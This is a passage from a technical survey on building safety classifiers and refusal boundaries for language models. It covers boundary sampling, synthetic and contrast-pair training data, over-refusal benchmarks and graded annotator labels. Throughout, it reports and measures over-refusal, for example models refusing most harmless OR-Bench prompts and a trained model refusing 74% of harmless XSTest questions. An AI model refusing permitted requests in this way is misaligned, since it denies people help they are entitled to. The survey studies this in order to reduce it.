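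Three things changed at once, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from choosing cases near the line. The new examples were easier to confuse, experts rather than crowd workers had labelled them, and about 40% were violations, up from about 5%. A model trained on 400 randomly chosen advertisements with expert labels would have helped separate these effects, although fewer than four of the 400 would typically have been clickbait.

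The test cases were selected the same way as the training cases, so the scores measure performance on confusable advertisements. That is the right thing to measure if the aim is to fix the boundary, but it doesn't show how the model does on ordinary advertisements.

### A guard model that was already good

In an experiment at NVIDIA, using more than 500 training examples improved a safety classifier only slightly. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before labelling prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. Its average F1 on safety benchmarks was 0.828 with 500 randomly chosen training examples and 0.842 with 5,000. Using the full training set did not raise the score further.

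The team then picked out difficult examples from the labelled data, those its models classified inconsistently, and trained the full-data model further on them. The model's average F1 rose from 0.841 to 0.848. Scores typically varied by up to 0.005 between runs, so the 0.007 gain may be real but is barely larger than the noise. Most of the gain came from judging answers, where F1 rose from 0.836 to 0.846, and scores on prompts changed little.

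On two tests where the model had to apply an unfamiliar policy, F1 fell from 0.878 to 0.875. This is about what one would expect, because cases near one policy's boundary can be far from another's. Labelling thousands of borderline cases therefore gives a developer information about the current policy, much of which may become less useful when the policy changes.

### Writing borderline prompts

Real traffic may contain too few borderline cases, especially before a product launches. Developers can then have a language model write some. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts from templates, and people labelled the results. A template might specify a forum post about self-harm by a teenage friend, with average spelling, that had to include the word "camera" and couldn't include the phrase "self-harm". Choosing these details at random made the texts more varied, and banning the obvious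 phrase kept a classifier from relying on it.

The labels mattered. In another test, the team generated twice as many examples as its labelled training set contained and assumed that each text matched the label requested in its prompt. Adding these examples made the classifier worse.

Synthetic examples were also a poor substitute for real ones. Markov and colleagues measured performance on real traffic by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well a classifier picks out forbidden cases across all thresholds. For hateful content, a classifier trained on public data scored 0.417. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and then 60,000 labelled pieces of real traffic raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the scores were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. The synthetic set seems to have mainly targeted hateful content, which may explain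 why it helped so little with self-harm.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues present RASS, a more targeted method that looks for harmless prompts a particular model is likely to refuse. Like OR-Bench, RASS uses Mixtral to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones. It then examines how the target model represents each prompt internally, whereas OR-Bench tests all its prompts on many models.

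The method needs two groups of reference prompts, one harmful and one made up of harmless prompts that several models refused. For each prompt, RASS takes the model's internal state at the last word and compresses it to a few dimensions, giving a point $g(x)$. If $\mathbf{m}_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mathbf{m}_{\text{over}}$ are the average points of the two groups, the direction from harmful prompts to wrongly refused ones is

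$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{m}_{\text{over}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert \mathbf{m}_{\text{over}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{harm}} \rVert}$$

and a new prompt's score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\big(g(x) - \mathbf{m}_{\text{harm}}\big)^\top \mathbf{v}}{\lVert g(x) - \mathbf{m}_{\text{harm}} \rVert}$$

RASS filters out prompts that are still harmful, then keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. The score measures a prompt's direction but not its distance along that direction. A plainly harmless prompt could therefore score as highly as one at the model's boundary if it lay in the same direction.

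In English, the selection worked very well for some models. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the unselected prompts and 61% of the selected ones, but the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused only 1.3% and 2.4%. The selected prompts make up MORBench, a test set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages. Selection was far less productive outside English, where Llama 2 7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts and only 1% of the Italian ones.

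Pan and colleagues also trained models on 2,400 selected prompts. For each prompt, they used a GPT-4o response as the one to prefer and the target model's own response as the one to avoid. For comparison, they trained the same models on rewritten prompts chosen at random.

| Harmless prompts refused | Llama 2, MORBench | Llama 2, OR-Bench hard subset | Qwen 2.5, MORBench | Qwen 2.5, OR-Bench hard subset |
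|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.6% | 76.5% | 25.4% | 52.3% |
| Trained on random prompts | 32.3% | 75.1% | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Trained on RASS prompts | 31.8% | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.5% |

The RASS prompts reduced refusals more than random prompts did in all four comparisons, but the advantage was at most 2.8 percentage points. On OR-Bench's hard subset, it was 1.3 points for both models, or about 13 prompts in 1,000. Llama 2 still refused nearly three quarters of the prompts in that subset. The effect may depend more on the training method than on the prompts, since training on FalseReject's questions and answers brought much larger improvements.

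Pan and colleagues conclude that RASS reduces over-refusal while preserving safety, but their training results cover only harmless prompts. A model that had become slightly more willing to answer everything would produce the same table. Xue and colleagues saw a side effect of this kind when they trained on harmless prompts close to harmful ones, so testing the model on harmful prompts before and after training would have been particularly useful.

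### Uncertainty in the wrong place

All of these methods use the model's own boundary to choose requests, and that boundary may be some way from the policy's. Labelling the chosen requests can still correct it. In the example with one scale of harmfulness, the classifier blocks from 50 and the policy from 70. The first requests it selects are around 50, annotators mark them as allowed, and the boundary moves up. In the example with two features, the classifier relies too much on alarming words, so the requests nearest its boundary are harmless ones with such words and dangerous ones without them. Labelling these requests would reduce that reliance, as long as the pool contains some.

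Choosing cases by a classifier's uncertainty works poorly when that uncertainty has nothing to do with the policy. The classifier might give middling scores to thousands of near-copies of one garbled message, or to anything in a language that was rare in its training data. Annotators would then spend their time on cases with obvious verdicts.

The usual remedy is to spread the selection over different kinds of content. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes a family of Google guard models, groups examples into clusters, finds those with probabilities nearest 0.5 and then takes examples from each cluster in turn. In the general comparison above, two methods that allow for variety did a little better than margin sampling, which reached 63.4%. Coreset, which tries to cover the whole data set, reached 64.0%, and BADGE, which combines variety with uncertainty, reached 64.6%. *Introducing GIST*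 (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026), more recent work from Google, presents a selection algorithm with mathematical guarantees for variety and usefulness together.

People can also help decide what counts as borderline. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a system for building image classifiers, looks for images that expose ambiguities in what the user means by a concept. It arranges them along dimensions people can understand, to help the user think about where the line should go. This addresses the policy's boundary more directly than choosing cases with a probability near 0.5, but it takes more of the user's time.

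A simpler mistake is to sample near 0.5 when the filter blocks at some other threshold. If it blocks at 0.1, as a cautious filter might, new labels most easily change the verdicts on cases that score near 0.1.

### Errors the classifier is sure of

Uncertainty sampling cannot find mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They could also label "all immigrants." as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were undesired. Neither phrase would have scored near 0.5, so more rounds of uncertainty sampling would not have selected either.

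Labelling some cases regardless of their scores can reveal errors that the model makes confidently. Markov and colleagues did this with their random stream, and ShieldGemma's developers reserved 10% of their selection for examples on which the model was confident. Neither paper reports how many errors this caught. A small random sample will probably miss rare errors. If a confident error affects one request in 10,000, a random sample of 500 requests has about a 5% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 requests.

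Looking for the cause of a classifier's verdict can take much less effort. Markov and colleagues removed words one at a time from training examples while the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16 and left only the part that produced the verdict. They estimated that about 97% of these remnants were unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. People trying to break the classifier found further problems, such as high hate scores for text containing a "#".

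The team then wrote examples to correct the problems it had found. To counter the bias against particular groups, it filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object like a black blanket, so that the correct label depended on the subject. These were the synthetic examples that raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Of the remedies for confident errors, this one is the best measured. Markov and colleagues say the examples reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

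### Labels near the line are less reliable

The cases that are hardest for a classifier are often hard for people too, so sampling near the boundary tends to collect the labels most likely to be wrong. Google's crowd workers agreed with experts at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang found that they could reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement between labellers was above about 0.8. Their experts' agreement on the harder task was just below this, at 0.78.

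Having several people label each case helps if their mistakes are independent. If each annotator gets 20% of borderline cases wrong, a majority vote of three gets about 10% wrong, at three times the labelling cost. It helps much less if they all misread the policy in the same way, and not at all if the policy doesn't settle the case.

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI worked on the labelling instructions instead. They held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between annotators and auditors, then added clearer definitions and many more borderline examples. They also searched for labelling mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to label the other. Auditors checked a sample of the cases where the model's label differed from the existing one. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators went through all of those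 cases again. Markov and colleagues consider these steps important but don't measure their effect.

Sending disputed cases back to people is safer than deleting them. A model's prediction is most likely to differ from a correct label when the case is borderline, so automatic deletion could remove the examples that the sampling was meant to find.

### A sample that no longer resembles traffic

About 40% of the cases that OpenAI's method selected were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random traffic. A classifier trained on the selected cases will tend to expect far more forbidden content than it will meet. If the only difference were the proportion of forbidden cases, a simple formula would correct its probabilities:

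$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's probability, $p$ is the corrected probability, $\pi_s$ is the proportion of forbidden cases in the training sample and $\pi$ is the proportion in traffic. With proportions of 40% and 3.4%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 5%. If a developer treated 0.5 as the real probability and blocked requests with that score, about 19 in 20 of the blocked requests would be harmless.

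Boundary-focused sampling doesn't meet the formula's condition, because it also changes which forbidden and allowed cases appear. It selects harmless requests that look unusually suspicious and many violations that are unusually mild. Setting the threshold on a separate random sample of real traffic is therefore safer. OpenAI's random stream keeps part of the training data close to ordinary use, and Markov and colleagues tested each version on about 5,500 pieces of production traffic.

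Test sets can be skewed in the same way. ShieldGemma's developers used one selection process to pick 15,000 examples and set aside 4,500 of them for testing, so scores on those examples reflect performance on difficult cases more than on everyday ones. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a separate, expert-labelled reference set that Pinterest uses to judge the decisions of both its human moderators and its language models. Expert labels make such a set trustworthy, but it still needs the right mix of cases.

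When violations are rare, a random test set has to be very large. At the rate OpenAI found in its random samples, 5,500 pieces of traffic would contain about five examples of self-harm. A sample of that size can give a good estimate of the false positive rate, but five violations are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably. Developers can test more of the high-scoring cases and weight the results to match real traffic, which gives a better estimate for the same number of labels. Even then, a forbidden case that the classifier scores near zero will turn up only by luck.

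## What do pairs that differ in one deciding detail teach?

A developer can create a case near the safety boundary, rather than search for one in traffic, by changing the deciding detail in a case that already has a label. This produces a contrast pair, two nearly identical cases with different correct labels. Such pairs have worked well as tests. Results from using them as training data are mixed, though a recent study of refusals found a large benefit.

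### Scoring by set

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take a test case $x$ and some measure of distance $d$. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the collection of all cases within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it, together with their correct labels:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

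A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually of cases labeled differently from $x$. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes that altered the right answer, and didn't try to write a formula for $d$. In one of their data sets, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Changing "two" dogs to "three", or the dogs to cats, made a true sentence false.

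Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every member right, including the original case. A model can score well case by case and badly by this measure. Suppose a classifier judges 80% of 200 cases correctly, and the cases form 100 pairs. If its 40 errors all fall in different pairs, it gets only 60 pairs entirely right. If they fall in the same 20 pairs, it gets 80 right. For sets of $k$ cases and an accuracy of $a$,

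$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - k(1-a)\big) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; a$$

so with four cases in each set, the same 80% accuracy could mean a consistency as low as 20%. A classifier that ignores the deciding detail altogether gives both members of a pair the same verdict. It gets half of the cases right and none of the pairs.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language data sets, none of them about safety, and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table gives five of the results as scores out of 100.

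| Task | Original test | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Across all ten data sets, models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited cases than on the originals. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the data sets and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited cases weren't simply harder. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are out of date.

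Consistency is a strict measure, so a low figure can look worse than it is. The photograph sets had about three members each. If the model's errors had been independent, it would have got about $0.764 \times 0.611^2$, or 29%, of the sets entirely right, which is close to its actual score of 30.1%. A high figure is only weak evidence that the model's boundary is right. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a boundary is wrong near a case but can't confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every possible variation.

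### What a pair rules out

Someone asks a chatbot, "Which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, so that I can store them apart?" Someone else asks the same question but ends it with "so that I can use it on my flatmate?" The chatbot should answer the first and refuse the second.

Any rule that depends only on what the two questions share has to give them the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. The pair therefore rules out the word "poisonous" as the whole reason for refusing, along with the subject of chemicals and the phrase "when mixed". In a classifier that adds up weighted features, the shared features cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

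$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_{\text{forbidden}} - \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_{\text{allowed}} = \mathbf{w}^\top\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{forbidden}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{allowed}}\right)$$

Only the features that differ can put the two questions on opposite sides of the line.

In the earlier example with two features, the classifier gave an alarming word more weight than the harm. Now add this pair to its training data, with the storage question at a harmfulness of 0.05 and the flatmate question at 0.95. The boundary with the widest margin then blocks a request when

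$$h + 0.15\,a \ge 0.575$$

where $h$ is harmfulness and $a$ marks an alarming word, as before. The word now counts for only 0.15 of the harmfulness scale. The dangerous request in bland wording, which used to get through at 0.9, is blocked.

But the line is still in the wrong place. The policy forbids requests from 0.70 up, while this rule blocks from 0.425 if there is an alarming word and from 0.575 if there isn't. The two questions are close in wording but far apart in harmfulness, so they remove most of the shortcut without showing where the line is. With a pair at 0.68 and 0.72, both containing an alarming word, the widest-margin rule would block from exactly 0.70, whether or not the request has an alarming word.

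A pair also leaves open everything in which its members differ. Only the second question mentions another person, so a classifier could conclude that "flatmate" is the danger sign. A third version, ending "so that I can warn my flatmate?", would rule that out. (When an AI agent asks to run a command, the deciding detail may be whether the user authorised it, which the command itself doesn't show.)

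### Pairs as a test of hate speech filters

XSTest, the collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, uses contrasts of this kind to test refusals. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had already used them in *HateCheck* to test hate speech filters. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate about what moderation systems get wrong, then used the answers and earlier research to design 29 kinds of test, with 3,728 posts in total. Eighteen kinds cover forms of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless posts, each minimally changed from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants".

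The researchers tested two versions of BERT, a small language model they had trained to detect hate, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of posts each classified correctly.

| Kind of post | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: strong dislike of a group | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
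| Harmless: praise for a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Hateful: a group's lives "do not matter" | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Harmless: no member of a group "deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective caught nearly all of the openly hateful posts, but it also flagged almost half of the praise and got fewer than one in 25 of the negated statements right. SiftNinja did very well on the harmless posts because it flagged hardly anything. Each would have looked excellent if tested on only one half of the collection, Perspective on the hateful posts and SiftNinja on the harmless ones.

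Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators judge each of the 3,901 posts they first wrote. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the posts. The team dropped the rest, along with posts built from the same templates. It also left out humour, because people don't agree on when a joke is hateful. HateCheck therefore tests whether a filter notices a deciding detail, but it is of little use for cases where people dispute the policy itself. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same approach in ten languages.

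### Training on edited examples

Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training because a model trained on them could learn new shortcuts from the way people write the edits. Other researchers have trained models on edited examples, which they call counterfactually augmented data.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A support vector machine trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80% of new originals but only 51% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. After training on both originals and edits, it correctly classified 84% of new originals and 87% of edited ones.

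The edits helped by breaking accidental associations. Among the original reviews, "romantic" tended to appear in positive ones and "horror" in negative ones. The workers had no reason to change either word, so each appeared in both the positive and the negative version of a review and stopped predicting the label.

Part of that gain could have come from having twice as much data, so a fairer comparison is with a model trained on 3,400 original reviews. BERT did slightly worse on ordinary reviews when trained with the edits than with the extra originals (88.5% against 90.2%), but much better on edited reviews (95.1% against 86.1%). Kaushik and colleagues also tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, and the edits gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

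The advantage disappeared when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained one model on 8,300 examples, most of them edits of 1,700 originals, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The model trained on edits did no better than the other on text from other sources, and it did worse on sentences with an added negation.

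The edited set had less variety, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Adding the edits improved on the 1,700 originals alone, but new examples would have helped as much. If writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, as earlier work suggested, there is little reason to collect edits as training data. Huang and colleagues still recommended them for testing.

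### When the edits cover only some of what matters

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the leading explanation for these failures. In its example, a picture caption mentions two children eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from the caption. An editor makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking", though changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. If every editor changes the verb, the number is always the same in both members of a pair, and the model learns that numbers don't matter.

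A pair teaches the model to ignore the features both examples share, even relevant ones. Joshi and He proved this for a simple linear model. If the edits that create the pairs change every relevant feature, the model learns to ignore only the accidental ones, as intended. If they change only some, it also learns to ignore the relevant features they left unchanged. When the edited features carry a small enough part of the signal, the model does worse than it would have without the edits.

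They then tested this on real data by training a model on one type of edit and testing it on others. A model trained only on edits that inserted words got 79% of new insertions right but only 55% of changes to a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples got 75% of the insertions and 69% of the negation changes right. When they added more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on text from other sources rose. The edits beat ordinary data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because a larger ordinary set already contains more kinds of variation.

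Better language models also seemed to benefit less from the edits. On text from other sources, BERT gained half a point from them, which is within the noise, while RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on more text, lost almost four. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser and more varied changes to film reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than people's minimal edits.

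The same thing could easily happen with a safety filter. Suppose a policy forbids a request if its stated purpose is to hurt someone, or if it asks for working instructions for a weapon, whatever the purpose. If the two requests in every training pair differ only in purpose, they contain the same amount of technical detail. The filter may then learn that detail doesn't matter and allow a request for full weapon instructions "for a school project."

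### Fewer misses and more false positives

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect sexism and hate speech, replacing part of the training data with edited posts without changing its size. On new posts from the original source, BERT's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. On posts from other sources, it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. This is a reasonable trade because a deployed content filter mostly handles posts from other sources.

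One of their pairs turns "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". The label changes correctly, but the edit removes the word "females". In the sexism data, 79% of the edits altered a gendered word, and all of them turned a sexist post into an acceptable one. A classifier could learn from these edits that mentioning women makes a post sexist.

In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this with posts that mention women or other groups, some hateful and some not. The table shows BERT's error rates.

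| Test posts | False positives, without and with edits | False negatives, without and with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16%, 37% | 64%, 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck posts about women | 32%, 49% | 57%, 41% |
| Hate speech, posts that name a group | 36%, 43% | 44%, 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24%, 8% | 35%, 13% |

In the first three rows, the edits reduced misses but increased false positives, much as a lower threshold would. F1 rose in all four rows, so the classifier improved overall. But the extra false positives affect people who mention their own group, including some who are reporting abuse.

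Both kinds of error fell for hate speech on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, such as "hate" to "love", and those words decide many HateCheck cases. This fits Joshi and He's account, in which a classifier does well on the kinds of change it saw in training. Sen and colleagues also found that an equal mix of edits to group names and other edits led to fewer false positives on hate speech than edits to group names alone.

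### Same political topic, different intent

In September 2026, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing tested paired examples on refusals in *Safety for Whom?*. They imagined a developer whose chatbot should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. No general guard model makes that distinction, so the chatbot has to learn it.

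The team used a method called self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself. They generated about 40,000 political prompts that the policy forbids and gave them to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with an added instruction to refuse. A guard model, WildGuard, checked that each response was a refusal. They then trained Qwen to produce those refusals without the instruction. On harmless prompts, the training instead kept Qwen's predictions close to the original model's.

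Without enough harmless examples, the model learned to refuse far too often. In one version, its refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on the forbidden political prompts, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest's harmless questions.

A language model made the pairs by rewriting each forbidden prompt as two new ones on the same subject, one asking for persuasion and the other for facts. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role Australia's border force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy, and the forbidden one asks for an argument that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. The team added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training mix, which already contained forbidden prompts on the same subjects. It then tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs, made from an older set of prompts on different subtopics.

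| Model and length of training | Harmless prompts refused, without and with pair data | Forbidden prompts refused, without and with pair data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes | 32.9%, 4.2% | 91.9%, 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes, another mix | 53.0%, 4.6% | 90.6%, 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12 passes | 82.0%, 28.7% | 85.3%, 81.0% |

With the pair data, the model in the first row wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts but answered 64 more forbidden ones. López-Ávila and colleagues don't report contrast consistency, the share of pairs handled correctly on both sides, but the two rates imply that it was at most 67% without the pair data and at least 84% with it. If real traffic contained as many forbidden prompts as harmless ones, a developer who thought answering a forbidden prompt was more than about seven times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one would still be better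 off without the pairs.

The effect was much larger than the differences the team saw when it repeated some training runs with a second random seed. It did not extend far beyond the topic of the pairs, though. In the two 12-pass comparisons, refusals on XSTest barely changed, so harmless halves about politics had little effect on how the model handled questions about killing a Python process.

It is less clear that the pairing itself caused the improvement. In the 12-pass runs, models trained without pair data still refused most of the harmless test prompts, even though their training mix included about 5,000 ordinary harmless prompts, so adding any harmless data isn't enough. But the pair data was also the main source of harmless prompts about politics. A run with 5,000 harmless political questions written without reference to any forbidden prompt would show whether closeness to forbidden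 prompts matters or only the subject.

The pairs may also contain a shortcut. In both examples the team published, the harmless prompt is a question beginning with "What" and the forbidden one is an instruction to argue for something. A model could sort such pairs by grammar and would still score well on the test pairs, which come from the same generator. A harder test would pair "What would most effectively turn voters against the border force?" with "Summarise the border force's role in the policy", where the question is the forbidden prompt.

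### Who writes the pairs, and who checks them

Experts wrote Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, usually taking one to three minutes per case, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 cases. Cases for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes each. Kaushik and colleagues' online workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and earned 65 cents per revision. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three other workers checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The whole project cost just under $10,800.

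Language models can make these edits much more cheaply than people, but they may fail to change the label. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared people's edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models. For hate speech, people's edits produced the best classifier on posts from other sources, with ChatGPT's a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task, without seeing the original posts. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits, and the smaller models did worse. Today's models would probably do better, but a developer would have to check their edits.

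A wrong label is especially damaging in a pair. If an edited post is still hateful but is labeled "harmless", it differs from the original only in some trivial word, and the pair counts as evidence that hate is not the reason for the label.

López-Ávila and colleagues used a language model to write the pairs and label which member was harmless. They used WildGuard to classify responses as refusals or not, both when preparing much of their training data and when testing the result. They did not have several people independently review the labels. One of the two published pairs includes a question about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. A blind check like the one Sen and colleagues used would take two people a few hours for 100 of the test pairs, and it would show how many of the remaining errors come from the trained model and how many from wrong labels.

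## Can annotators record how far a case lies from the line?

Contrast pairs and boundary-focused sampling both need cases near the line. A developer who has mostly clear-cut cases can instead ask annotators for a graded label, such as a severity score from 0 to 100. Graded labels carry more information than verdicts, but most published methods grade something other than distance from a policy's line.

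### What a distance judgement is worth

In the earlier example, harmfulness runs from 0 to 100 and the policy forbids requests at 70 or above. Suppose an annotator labels a request at 20 "safe". That verdict shows only that the line is above 20. If the annotator instead judges that the request is about 50 points below the line, the developers can add 20 and 50 and estimate the line at 70. With a typical error of 15 in such judgements, the estimate is rough, but no number of verdicts on clear-cut requests could produce it.

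Asking more people makes the estimate more precise. If $n$ annotators make independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 25 annotators this is

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{25}} = 3$$

and the developers could be about 95% sure that the line is between 64 and 76.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the annotators share. Suppose people underestimate long distances by 10%, so that they judge a true distance of 50 to be 45 on average. The estimate then settles at 65, a bias of 5, which is larger than the standard error after 25 judgements. Asking more annotators would reduce the standard error but not the bias, so the developers would become more confident in the wrong answer.

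Both kinds of error are probably smaller for nearer cases. A ten per cent error on a distance of 10 is one point. If the random error is also proportional to distance, one judgement of a request 10 points from the line is as precise as the average of 25 judgements of the request at 20. Borderline cases are therefore still more useful than distant ones. The halving search described earlier narrowed the line's position to a range of 7.5 points with three correct verdicts, so distance judgements are attractive mainly when borderline cases are hard to find.

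Developers can detect a bias of this kind by collecting judgements at several distances. With the same 10% underestimate, annotators would place requests at 0 and 20 an average of 63 and 45 points from the line. The requests are 20 points apart but the judgements differ by only 18, so the developers could infer that all the judgements are 10% too small, correct them, and recover the line at 70. This works only if annotators underestimate every distance by the same percentage.

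Distance judgements could also remove the shortcut in the two-feature example, where the classifier relied on alarming words. None of the safe examples contained such a word, so their distances from the line can differ only because of harmfulness, and those differences determine how much weight harmfulness should have. An unsafe request that has a harmfulness of 0.8 and contains an alarming word is 0.1 past the line at 0.7. Harmfulness alone accounts for that distance, so the word should get a weight of zero. But if the annotators overreact to alarming words, the classifier will learn to do the same.

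In practice the developers don't know where a request sits on a scale of harmfulness. They would have to train a classifier that uses a request's text to predict the distance annotators would give it, and the boundary would be where the prediction crosses zero. The error of 15 and the bias of 10% are also invented, and real annotators might do better or much worse.

### Stated confidence

The easiest extra question to ask annotators is how sure they are. Most of the effort of labeling goes into reading the case, so answering this question adds little work, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data*.

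Nguyen (2014), in *Efficient Learning with Soft Label Information and Multiple Annotators*, a thesis that draws on work with Hamed Valizadegan and Milos Hauskrecht, tested several ways of using the answers. Each training example has features $\mathbf{x}_i$, a yes-or-no verdict and the annotator's probability $p_i$ that the answer is yes. The simplest method fits a linear score to the probabilities by minimising

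$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i - p_i\right)^2 + Q(\mathbf{w})$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $Q$ is an optional penalty that discourages overfitting. The verdicts then serve to choose the threshold.

On five public data sets with simulated confidences, this method beat ordinary classifiers trained on verdicts alone. In the thesis's main example, moderate random errors in the probabilities reduced this advantage, and strong ones made the method worse than the ordinary classifiers. A second method used only the order of the probabilities. If an annotator gives one case 0.9 and another 0.6, the classifier learns to score the first case higher and ignores the size of the difference. The second method kept its advantage at all three levels of random error.

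Nguyen measured performance by the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. This measure depends only on how the classifier orders the cases, so the results don't show whether stated confidence helps place a threshold.

The thesis also used real judgements from three experts, who each assessed 377 patient cases for a dangerous reaction to the drug heparin. Pairs of experts agreed on 77% to 85% of the yes-or-no verdicts, but on only 55% to 61% of the labels when they could choose between a strong and a weak version of each answer. Classifiers trained on these finer, noisier labels still did better than those trained on the verdicts. *Learning with Confidence*, a more recent study, found in simulations that such labels have the most potential when examples are few or one class is rare, as forbidden cases usually are. In *Active Learning of Classification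 Models with Likert-Scale Feedback*, Xue and Hauskrecht combine graded confidence with a rule for choosing which cases to label.

Confidence is a poor substitute for distance in clear-cut cases because it stops rising as distance grows. An annotator may be 99% sure that a request at 5 is safe and just as sure about a request at 20, though one is 15 points closer to the line.

A method called positive-confidence learning shows how much this matters. Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama (2017), in *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data*, trained classifiers on examples from only one class, each with a confidence $r_i$, the probability that a case with those features belongs to the class. Training minimises

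$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell\big(g(\mathbf{x}_i)\big) + \frac{1-r_i}{r_i}\,\ell\big(-g(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)\right]$$

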